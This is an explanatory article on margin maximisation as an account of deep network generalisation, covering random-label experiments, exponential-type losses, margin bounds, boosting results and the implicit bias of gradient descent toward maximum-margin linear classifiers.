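# Margin maximisation under exponential-type losses as an explanation of why deep networks generalise

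## Background: overfitting, training losses and margins

Margin maximisation is one proposed explanation of why deep neural networks predict well on data outside their training set. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples, so according to older statistical thinking they should predict poorly. Theorists worked out the margin explanation mainly between 2018 and 2020. According to this explanation, the usual training procedure for classifiers keeps widening the margin by which the network gets its training examples right, and this limits how complicated the resulting function can be.

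### Overfitting and complexity control

A classifier's training error is the fraction of its training examples that it mislabels. Its test error is the fraction it mislabels among new examples from the same source. This fraction estimates the probability that it will mislabel a new example. Generalisation means performance on new examples.

A model overfits when its training error is low but its test error is high. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the standard example, in which a cubic and a polynomial of degree eight are each fitted to points from a cubic curve with a little noise added. The degree-eight polynomial passes closer to the points but predicts new ones worse, because its extra bends follow the noise.

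The classical remedy for overfitting is complexity control, which restricts the set of functions training can produce. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. The capacity of a class of functions is its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If training can return only functions from a class with finite capacity, then with enough data, and with high probability, every function in the class has a training error close to its true error, whatever the source of the data. The smaller the capacity, the stronger this guarantee. A low training error is then evidence of a low error on new data from the same source.

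A designer can get such a guarantee by choosing a small class, or by choosing a large one and penalising its more complicated members. The most familiar penalty for neural networks is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss.

### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how poorly this theory fits deep networks. They trained standard image classifiers after replacing the label of every training picture with a random one. One classifier was a reduced version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights. They trained it on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so it had about 33 weights per image. Trained on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures),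 the network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. Trained on random labels with the same architecture and settings, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives.

The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels. So a network can learn the remaining signal while also memorising the noise. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network (defined below) with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the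 number in the Inception network they trained on those images.

Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, shows the problem for the classical account most clearly. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how well the best-matching function in the class agrees with those signs, averaged over many random draws. A class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, the maximum, and a test-error bound containing this number then gives no guarantee. The experiment also undercuts the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture could express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if the reachable functions formed a simple class, random labels would have produced a high training error, and they did not.

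The explicit penalties do not account for the good results either. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, and weight decay with data augmentation raised it to 89.05%. ImageNet supports this less clearly, because switching off all the regularisers cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, though that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

In a recent follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 copies of a convolutional network from different random starting weights. Copies trained on true labels made similar predictions on unseen images. Copies trained on the same set of random labels agreed on the training images but disagreed on unseen ones, and became more confident in their conflicting predictions as training went on. A fitted curve suggests that reaching 95% training accuracy on a very large training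 set takes about 35 passes with random labels, compared with about 10 with true labels. Fitting the training set therefore leaves predictions on unseen images largely undetermined, but with true labels something makes them similar across training runs.

Not everyone finds this mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, an older kind of model that places a probability distribution over functions, and argues that long-standing theory already covers it. The theory in question gives each function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

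true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

This bound depends on the weight of the function that training returned, not on the size of the class, and a network that compresses to a small file can have a high weight. This seems right, and it shows that the random-label experiment defeats only some of the older theory. But a bound of this kind gives a guarantee for a network after training, and doesn't explain why gradient descent should find a network with a good guarantee. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still says that networks generalise better than the classical approaches "can guarantee or explain".

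### Implicit bias

Many theorists have looked for the answer in implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to pick certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) give another small example with polynomials in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. They fit a smooth curve from n noisy samples, using a sum of p standard polynomials of increasing degree. As p grows, test error first falls, then rises to a peak at p = n, where the fitted curve can just pass through every point, and then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

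Past the peak, infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the samples exactly. Gradient descent started at zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the usual scaling of these polynomials, a high-degree term needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so this solution relies mostly on low-degree terms and uses high-degree terms only a little, to fit the noise. The result resembles that of training with a very weak penalty on the squared coefficients, although no penalty was imposed.

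A small norm alone does not explain low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted a collection of handwritten digits exactly with a smallest-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. To explain generalisation by implicit bias, researchers therefore have to identify which quantity the algorithm keeps small or large, and why that quantity should matter for test error. In classification, the leading candidate is the margin. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label experiment does not yet rule out data-dependent bounds, including margin bounds.

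### Four losses and the margin

For a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a network can output a single number f(x) for each input x, with the sign of f(x) giving the predicted class. The margin of an example with label y is m = y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

Training minimises a loss, a measure of misfit that is added up or averaged over the training set and varies more smoothly than the number of mistakes. That number jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The exponential loss of an example is e^(−m), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Cross-entropy, the usual choice in practice, converts the outputs into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes and a single output, the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and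 cross-entropy is the same as the logistic loss. The square loss is (f(x) − y)². Since y² = 1, it equals (1 − m)², so it too depends only on the margin.

| Margin | Exponential | Logistic and two-class cross-entropy | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 16 |

The exponential-type losses, which include the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses, keep falling as the margin grows and never reach zero. The square loss is zero at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it, so a correctly classified example with a margin of 5 has a loss sixteen times that of an example on the boundary between the classes.

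A misclassified example adds at least 1 to the exponential loss and at least ln 2, about 0.693, to the logistic loss. Once the total loss over the training set drops below that threshold, every example is classified correctly. Lyu and Li (2019) start their analysis in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* at this point. Data are called separable if some setting of the model classifies them without error. On separable data, an exponential-type loss still slopes downward after every example is classified correctly, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights.

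### Why the margin needs normalising

Some of that further fall in the loss comes from scaling up the weights, which doesn't change the predicted classes. Most of the theory deals with ReLU networks that multiply the input by a matrix of weights, replace every negative number in the result with zero, and repeat this layer by layer, ending with a plain multiplication. With two layers, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Multiplying z by a positive number c also multiplies σ(z) by c, so doubling W₁ doubles the output, and doubling W₂ as well doubles it again.

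Let W₁ have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and let W₂ be (1, −1). The input (3, 1), with label +1, gives 2 and 0 after the first layer and an output of 2. The input (1, 2), with label −1, gives 0 and 3, and an output of −3. Doubling both matrices has these effects:

| | Original weights | Both layers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Output for (3, 1), label +1 | 2 | 8 |
| Output for (1, 2), label −1 | −3 | −12 |
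| Total exponential loss | 0.185 | 0.00034 |
| Total square loss | 5 | 170 |
| Product norm ρ | 3.74 | 14.97 |
| Smallest margin divided by ρ | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The outputs are four times as large, but the classifier makes the same prediction on every input. The exponential loss has fallen by a factor of more than 500 even though the classifier has not improved. The square loss has risen because the margins were already above 1.

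The general property is homogeneity. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies every output by c^L. For ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside a layer), L is the number of layers. Vardi points out that a network can have biases in its first layer and still be homogeneous, but that biases in later layers break the property, as do skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Residual networks, a widely used design for images, depend on skip connections, so theorems that assume homogeneity do not cover them.

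Homogeneity allows a clean separation of size from direction. Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, write each weight matrix W_k as ρ_k V_k, where ρ_k is its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and V_k has norm 1. The product norm is ρ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_L, and the network with the matrices V_k in place of the W_k is the normalised network. For every input,

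output = ρ × normalised output.

Because ρ is positive, the two networks always predict the same class. The normalised margin is the smallest margin over the training set divided by ρ, which removes the effect of the weights' size, so only a change in their direction can alter it. Lyu and Li instead divide by the length of the vector containing all the weights, raised to the power L. In the example, their version is 2/9 before the doubling and 8/36 after it, so it doesn't change either.

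### How the weights move

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps. It is often easier to analyse, and many of the theorems concern it. Interpolation means fitting the training targets exactly. This is possible with finite weights under the square loss, which is zero when each output equals its target of +1 or −1, but an exponential-type loss stays above zero at every finite output.

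Practitioners also commonly use normalisation, which removes the effect of the scale of a layer's weights during training. Batch normalisation does this by rescaling each unit's activity to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. Weight normalisation does it by treating the length and direction of the weights as separate quantities.

Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020), in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks*, argued that gradient descent on an exponential-type loss makes the weights grow without limit while their direction moves towards a solution with a large normalised margin. They considered this hidden complexity control the likely reason such networks predict well. Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, acknowledged that the mechanism cannot explain the good results of networks trained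 with the square loss.

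## Why a large margin was expected to mean low test error

Poggio and colleagues could treat a large normalised margin as complexity control because of a line of theorems, beginning in the 1990s, that bound a classifier's test error using its margins on the training examples, relative to the size of its weights. Intuitively, if every training example has a large margin, small changes to the weights do not alter any prediction on the training set, so a rough, and therefore short, description of the weights is enough to reproduce those predictions. A function with a short description is simple in the sense of Occam's razor, even if it has many weights.

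### The margin bound

The bound uses Rademacher complexity, described above for classifiers that output +1 or −1. For a class F of functions with real-valued outputs, and n training inputs, the definition is

R(F) = (1/n) × E[ max over f in F of s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ) ],

where s₁ to sₙ are independent random signs and E is the average over them. The size of the outputs now counts, so doubling every function in the class doubles its complexity.

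Fix a margin γ > 0 before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R(F)/γ + 3√[ln(2/δ) / 2n].

The last term allows for an unlucky training sample. The standard derivation uses the ramp loss, which is 1 when an example's margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and decreases linearly in between. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) sets out this derivation for any number of classes.

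With two classes, the argument runs as follows. Every misclassified example has a ramp loss of 1, so the test error is at most the expected ramp loss on new examples. By a general theorem, that expected loss exceeds the average ramp loss on the training set by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, plus the sampling term. The ramp is never steeper than 1/γ, so the complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times that of the outputs. The training average is at most the fraction of training examples with margins below γ, because only those examples have any ramp loss and none has more than 1.

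The margin helps by limiting the slope of the ramp. A plain count of mistakes has no finite slope that could limit the complexity, because it jumps at a margin of zero, where a tiny change in the output can change the count. A larger γ makes the ramp gentler and the second term smaller, but more training examples have margins below γ.

### The size of the weights and their number

For linear classifiers, f(x) = w·x, we assume that w has length at most B and every input has length at most r. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ, and the maximum is B times the length of that sum. With random signs the inputs partly cancel, so the sum has an average length of at most r√n. Dividing by n gives the complexity bound R(F) ≤ Br/√n, in which the number of weights doesn't appear.

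With 50,000 training examples and B and r both equal to 1, the complexity term at γ = 0.1 is 0.09, and the sampling term at 95% confidence is 0.02. If 2% of the training examples have margins below 0.1, the test error is at most about 13%, however many entries w has. At γ = 0.01 the complexity term rises to 0.89, which makes the bound almost useless.

Peter Bartlett proved a result of this kind for neural networks, first in a conference paper, *For valid generalization …* (1996), and then in full in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). The networks had L layers of sigmoid units, which squash their input into a fixed range, and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit summed to at most A. With d numbers per input, the gap between the test error and an estimate from the training set shrinks like

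(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) × √(ln d / n),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The network can have any number of units. Earlier bounds used the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class can assign every possible pattern of labels, and for neural networks this grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett instead counted the points on which the class can produce every pattern with some clearance γ. For two-layer networks with unlimited units but bounded weights, the VC dimension is infinite and the count with clearance is finite.

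The exponent of A in this bound rises quickly with depth, from 3 with two layers to 15 with five, so doubling A multiplies the five-layer bound by more than 32,000. Still, Bartlett took the result as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples could predict well, and as support for weight decay and for stopping training early.

Bartlett stated this result for networks with a small squared error, because networks at the time were usually trained on the square loss. An example with a margin below α has a squared error above (1 − α)², so if the average squared error is ε, at most a share ε/(1 − α)² of the examples can have margins below α. For example, an average of 0.01 leaves at most 4% of examples with margins below 0.5. Margin bounds therefore apply to networks trained with the square loss as well as those trained with exponential-type losses. Exponential-type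 losses have a special role only in the later theory of what gradient descent does.

### Maximum margin and minimum norm

The linear bound depends on B/γ, so a larger margin does not tighten it if the weights have grown in proportion. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes the same point about deep networks, for which a bound containing the margin alone could not be valid because of the rescaling shown earlier.

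One way to find the best ratio is to fix the size of the weights and maximise the smallest margin. Another is to fix the smallest margin and minimise the size of the weights. Both give the same classifier. Suppose the data are separable, and let γ* be the best smallest margin that any w of length 1 can reach. Dividing a w that reaches it by γ* gives a vector whose smallest margin is 1 and whose length is 1/γ*. No shorter vector can reach a smallest margin of 1, because rescaling a vector of length N that does so to length 1 gives a smallest margin of at least 1/N. This cannot exceed γ*, so N is at least 1/γ*.

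Support vector machines, the classic large-margin method for linear classifiers, solve the second version of the problem, which is to find the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The same argument applies to a homogeneous network of order L, with w now the vector of all its weights. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies the margins by c^L, so the minimum length is (γ*)^(−1/L). For example, it is 10 when L = 3 and γ* = 0.001.

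### Boosting as the first test

The margin explanation had its first serious test in boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, often small decision trees, by a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, adds one classifier per round and trains it mainly on the examples that the current vote gets wrong or only just right. With labels of +1 and −1, each example's importance in the next round is proportional to e^(−m), where m is its label times the vote total. AdaBoost therefore reduces the exponential loss step by step.

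Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, boosted decision trees on a standard letter-recognition dataset. After five trees the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. At 1,000 trees, with more than two million nodes in total, the test error had fallen to 3.1%. A theory based on classifier size would predict overfitting.

They explained the result by the margins, which for a vote means the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. Dividing by the total vote plays the same role here as dividing by the product norm ρ does for a network. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did. For two classes and a finite set H of possible trees, they proved that for every θ > 0, with high probability,

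test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √[(ln n × ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n].

The number of trees in the vote doesn't appear in the bound. The proof replaces the full vote with a small committee, drawn at random from the trees in proportion to their voting weights. For an example with margin θ, the chance that a committee of N trees has a margin below θ/2 is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). Getting this limit below one in a thousand takes about 220 trees at a margin of 0.5 and about 5,500 at a margin of 0.1. A vote with large margins therefore behaves much like a small committee, and there are relatively few possible small committees. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for quantitative predictions, and offered them to explain the shape of the error curves.

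Leo Breiman then followed this logic to try to improve on AdaBoost. His *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) proved a sharper bound and introduced arc-gv, an algorithm that under suitable conditions makes the smallest margin as large as possible. It differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weights. Let e be a tree's weighted agreement with the labels, on a scale from −1 to 1. AdaBoost gives the tree a weight of ½ ln[(1 + e)/(1 − e)], and arc-gv subtracts ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] from that, where s is the smallest margin reached so far. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but, in almost every case, a higher test error. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

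Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting. Like Breiman, they fixed the size of the trees, at 16 leaves each, but they also measured their depth. The table gives averages over ten random splits of each dataset, with AdaBoost first and arc-gv second.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
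|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Breiman's finding was reproduced on all five datasets, but arc-gv had also built deeper trees. For the same number of leaves, deeper trees come from a larger set of possible trees. The bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as the margins, so a method that raises both can have a worse guarantee. Individual arc-gv trees also had a wider gap between training and test error on every dataset. This explanation is weak for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths hardly differ and the gaps are 1.9 and 2.0 percentage points, yet the test error of the vote nearly doubles.

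Reyzin and Schapire then repeated the comparison with decision stumps, trees that make a single test and so all have about the same complexity. After 100 rounds, arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three of the five datasets, but arc-gv had raised it by lowering the other margins. AdaBoost's average margin was larger on all five, for example 0.27 against 0.07 on the breast cancer data. AdaBoost also had lower test error on every dataset except breast cancer, mostly by small amounts. Reyzin and Schapire never found a base classifier of constant complexity with which arc-gv got higher margins overall, so they could not run the cleanest test of the theory.

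This reply defended the margin bound but weakened the simple claim that larger margins mean lower test error. The bound depends on how many examples have margins below each threshold, not just on the smallest margin. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a bound sharper than Breiman's using a different summary of the margins, and suggested that the smallest margin may not be crucial. This matters for deep networks because the normalised margin in the later theorems is the smallest margin.

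### The spectral bound of 2017

Interest in margin bounds for networks revived after the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Any useful measure of complexity had to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one with the same architecture trained on random labels. Bartlett and colleagues proposed a measure based on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network, the product of the spectral norms limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.

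For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, their spectral complexity, in its simplest form, is

C = (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖) × [ Σₖ (bₖ / ‖Wₖ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2),

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm and bₖ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wₖ. (The general form measures bₖ from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity for a residual network.) With high probability, for every γ > 0 and every choice of weights,

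test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + a term of order C‖X‖ ln(width) / (γn) + a sampling term,

up to further logarithmic factors. Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the training inputs, so it grows like √n and the middle term shrinks like 1/√n. The width is the largest dimension of any layer. With several classes, an example's margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. Doubling a weight matrix doubles both C and the margins, so scaling up the weights gains nothing.

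To prove the bound, Bartlett and colleagues approximated each weight matrix by one from a finite list and tracked the error through the network. Each later layer can multiply the error by at most a factor of its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of these norms. The number of possible combinations of listed matrices then limits the Rademacher complexity. They also proved that any Rademacher bound for the class of all networks with a given limit on the product of spectral norms must include that product.

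The experiment used two copies of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step from a few examples at a time) and no regularisation. One copy was trained on the true labels and the other on random labels. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions. After division by C‖X‖/n, the margins of the network trained on random labels were clearly smaller, so the bound correctly ranked it as the worse of the two. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, while the normalised margins stabilised.

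Comparisons between datasets also mostly fitted the expectation that a large margin means low test error. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, margins were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and test error was large. Weight decay did not visibly change the margins, which is consistent with its small effect on test error.

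This is good evidence that normalised margins are related to the difficulty of a task. It is weaker evidence that they explain generalisation, since the comparisons involve a few datasets and essentially one architecture, and larger tests came later. Bartlett and colleagues also pointed out that their theorem covers networks with large margins, but nobody had shown that stochastic gradient descent finds such networks.

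### How large the bounds are

For networks of practical size, bounds of this kind usually come out far above 1, and so guarantee nothing, since no test error can exceed 100%. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with an earlier bound in which the complexity is of order

r × ρ × √(L/n),

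where r is again the largest input length and ρ is the product norm. Dividing by γ turns ρ into one over the normalised margin, so this is the bound that fits the later theory most directly.

Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a rank of 10, meaning its outputs vary in only ten independent directions, and that it stretches all ten equally. Its Frobenius norm is then √10. With five layers, inputs of length 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity is about 3.2, ignoring constants. The output of such a network is never longer than the input, so no margin can exceed 1, and the bound is vacuous even with the best possible margins. The spectral bound avoids this product of Frobenius norms, but Ledent and colleagues describe it as largely vacuous too.

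Several papers from 2026 reduce the excess. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives a Rademacher bound for a family of deep function classes. In almost all cases, the bound's explicit dependence on depth grows at most linearly with the depth L, up to constants and logarithms. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a spectral-norm bound from a tighter one by replacing terms of the form ln(1 + x) with x. When x is 1,000, this replaces 6.9 with 1,000, so the tighter bound can be exponentially smaller. The true gap between training and test error could still be far below both bounds. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds for networks with few layers that take the starting weights into account.

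Ledent and colleagues use the fact that weight matrices in trained deep networks tend to have approximately low rank. For L layers of width w and rank k, their bound requires on the order of wkL² training examples, compared with w²L² when all the weights are counted. With five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is 250,000 examples instead of 25 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the smaller number is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

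In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they held the spectral norms at 1 and widened the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000 units. At intermediate settings, which combine rank with norms, their bound stayed fairly flat between widths of 300 and 700, as did the test error, while the bound from counting weights kept growing. Their bounds remain vacuous for large networks unless someone optimises them aggressively. Most bounds that fall below 1 for practical networks come from other techniques, such as compressing the trained network.

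The rank-based improvement also changes how strongly the bound depends on the margin. A setting chosen for each layer moves the bound between measuring norms and counting effective weights. At the norm end, the bound depends strongly on the ratio of weight size to margin. At the counting end, where the sample requirement is wkL², the margin affects the complexity term only through logarithms. In the experiments, optimising the bound often selected the counting end for the convolutional layers.

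## Gradient descent finds the largest margin in linear classifiers

Margin bounds can explain generalisation only if training reaches weights with a large normalised margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this happens for linear classifiers. When gradient descent minimises an exponential-type loss on separable data, the weights grow without bound, while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the one a support vector machine would find. This happens without any penalty on the size of the weights.

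### The theorem

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, we multiply each input by its label and write z = yx. The margin of an example is then w·z, and the normalised margin is the smallest w·z divided by ‖w‖, the length of w.

Let ŵ be the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. As the previous section showed, its direction has the largest possible normalised margin γ, and its length is 1/γ. The theorem states that after t steps of gradient descent

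w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t),

where the remainder r(t) grows no faster than ln ln t. For almost all datasets r(t) stays bounded. (The exceptions have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution.) Either way the first term eventually dwarfs the second, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The theorem requires a fixed step size that is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. The loss must be smooth and decrease towards zero, with a slope that shrinks like e^(−m) at large margins m. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify, and they lead to the same limit even though they penalise misclassified examples very differently.

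The starting weights don't affect the limit either. In the polynomial example of the first section, gradient descent found the smallest solution because it started at zero. With an exponential-type loss, the weights grow so large that any starting point becomes negligible.

The result also holds for more than two classes. For almost all separable datasets, training with cross-entropy and one weight vector per class makes the weights converge in direction to the set of vectors with the smallest total squared length for which the correct class's output exceeds every other output by at least 1. Appending a 1 to every input is the usual way to include a constant term b. Gradient descent then finds the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², while a standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone, so the two classifiers can differ.

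### Why only the closest examples count

For the exponential loss, added up over the training set, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

e^(−m₁)z₁ + … + e^(−mₙ)zₙ.

Each example pulls the weights towards its own z, with a strength of e to the minus its margin.

These pulls cannot cancel at finite weights, because every z has a positive component along any vector v that separates the data, and so does the sum of the pulls. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step, brings the gradient to zero. This can happen only if every margin grows without limit, which sends the loss to zero and the length of w to infinity.

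Suppose the direction of w converges to a unit vector u, so that w is roughly gu for some large number g. An example's margin is then about g(u·z). If one example has u·z = 0.1 and another has u·z = 0.2, the first is weighted e^(0.1g) times as heavily in the gradient as the second. That factor is 2.7 when g is 10 and about 22,000 when g is 100. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margin therefore dominate the gradient. These are the support vectors, the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes.

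Since the weights grow without limit, almost all of their final length comes from the pulls of the support vectors. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with coefficients that are zero or positive. Rescale u so that its smallest margin is 1, and call the result q. It has three properties:

- every margin q·zᵢ is at least 1;
- q = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ, with every aᵢ at least 0;
- aᵢ = 0 for every example whose margin is above 1.

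These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for solving a constrained problem, applied to the support vector machine. For a linear classifier they guarantee the best solution. Let v be any other vector whose margins are all at least 1. Then

v·q = Σ aᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ Σ aᵢ = Σ aᵢ(q·zᵢ) = ‖q‖².

The second equality holds because aᵢ is zero wherever q·zᵢ differs from 1. Since v·q is at most ‖v‖‖q‖, v must be at least as long as q, so q is the shortest such vector, ŵ. The argument requires the margin to be linear in the weights. This isn't true of deep networks, so a KKT point need not be the best solution.

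This derivation assumes that the direction converges. To prove it, Soudry and colleagues substituted w = ŵ ln t + r into the update rule. A support vector has ŵ·z = 1, so its margin is about ln t and its contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−ln t), or 1/t. The term ŵ ln t grows by about ŵ/t per step. These 1/t terms cancel, and the remaining changes in r shrink faster than 1/t, so for almost all datasets their sum is finite.

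### A worked example

Suppose two training examples, multiplied by their labels, are z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (3, 1). A unit vector at angle θ to the horizontal axis gives them margins of cos θ and 3 cos θ + sin θ. The first margin is at most 1, and equals 1 only at θ = 0, where the second is 3. So the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), its normalised margin is 1, and z₁ is the only support vector.

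Under gradient flow on the total exponential loss, the two weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) + 3e^(−3w₁−w₂),

dw₂/dt = e^(−3w₁−w₂).

From zero weights, both examples start with a pull of strength 1, so the weights first move in the direction (4, 1), at an angle of 0.245 radians to the best one. The pull of z₂ then fades quickly, because its margin grows about three times as fast as the other example's. Only z₂ moves the second weight, which levels off at (ln 4.5)/7, or about 0.215. The first weight keeps growing at a rate of about e^(−w₁), so it grows like ln t.

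| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Angle to best direction | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.52 | 0.212 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.9965 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.215 | 0.0010 | 0.031 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.215 | 0.0000010 | 0.016 | 0.9999 |

At time 1,000, z₁ pulls with a strength of about 0.001 and z₂ with about 0.0000000008. The direction is still improving because the first weight is outgrowing the second, not because anything pushes the second back towards zero.

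The normalised margin in this example is the cosine of the angle, so it approaches 1 faster than the angle approaches 0. This happens because the only support vector points in the best direction. When there are several support vectors pointing in different directions, turning slightly away from the best direction usually lowers at least one of their margins in proportion to the turn.

Although the limiting direction doesn't depend on the initial weights, the direction at finite times can depend on them heavily. If the weights start at (0, 5), the second weight stays at about 5, and after a million units of time the angle to the maximum-margin direction is still 0.35 radians, or 20 degrees. Reducing the angle to 0.031 radians would take about 10^70 units of time, compared with 1,000 when the weights start at zero.

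### How fast the direction converges

The loss falls much faster than the direction converges. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short proof of the rate for gradient flow on the average exponential loss L, with inputs of length at most 1. The strengths of the pulls average to L, so the gradient is no longer than L. Every z has a component of at least γ along the best direction, so the gradient is at least γL long. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which therefore lies between γ²L² and L². Put differently, 1/L grows at a rate between γ² and 1. Starting from a loss of L₀, this gives

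1/(1/L₀ + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L₀ + γ²t).

The loss is therefore of order 1/t. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) obtains an upper bound of 1/(γ²t) by much the same argument.

This implies that the weights grow. With inputs of length at most 1, no margin can exceed ‖w‖, so L is at least e^(−‖w‖), and ‖w‖ is therefore at least ln(1/L₀ + γ²t). The theorem gives the exact leading term of ‖w‖, which is (ln t)/γ because ŵ has length 1/γ.

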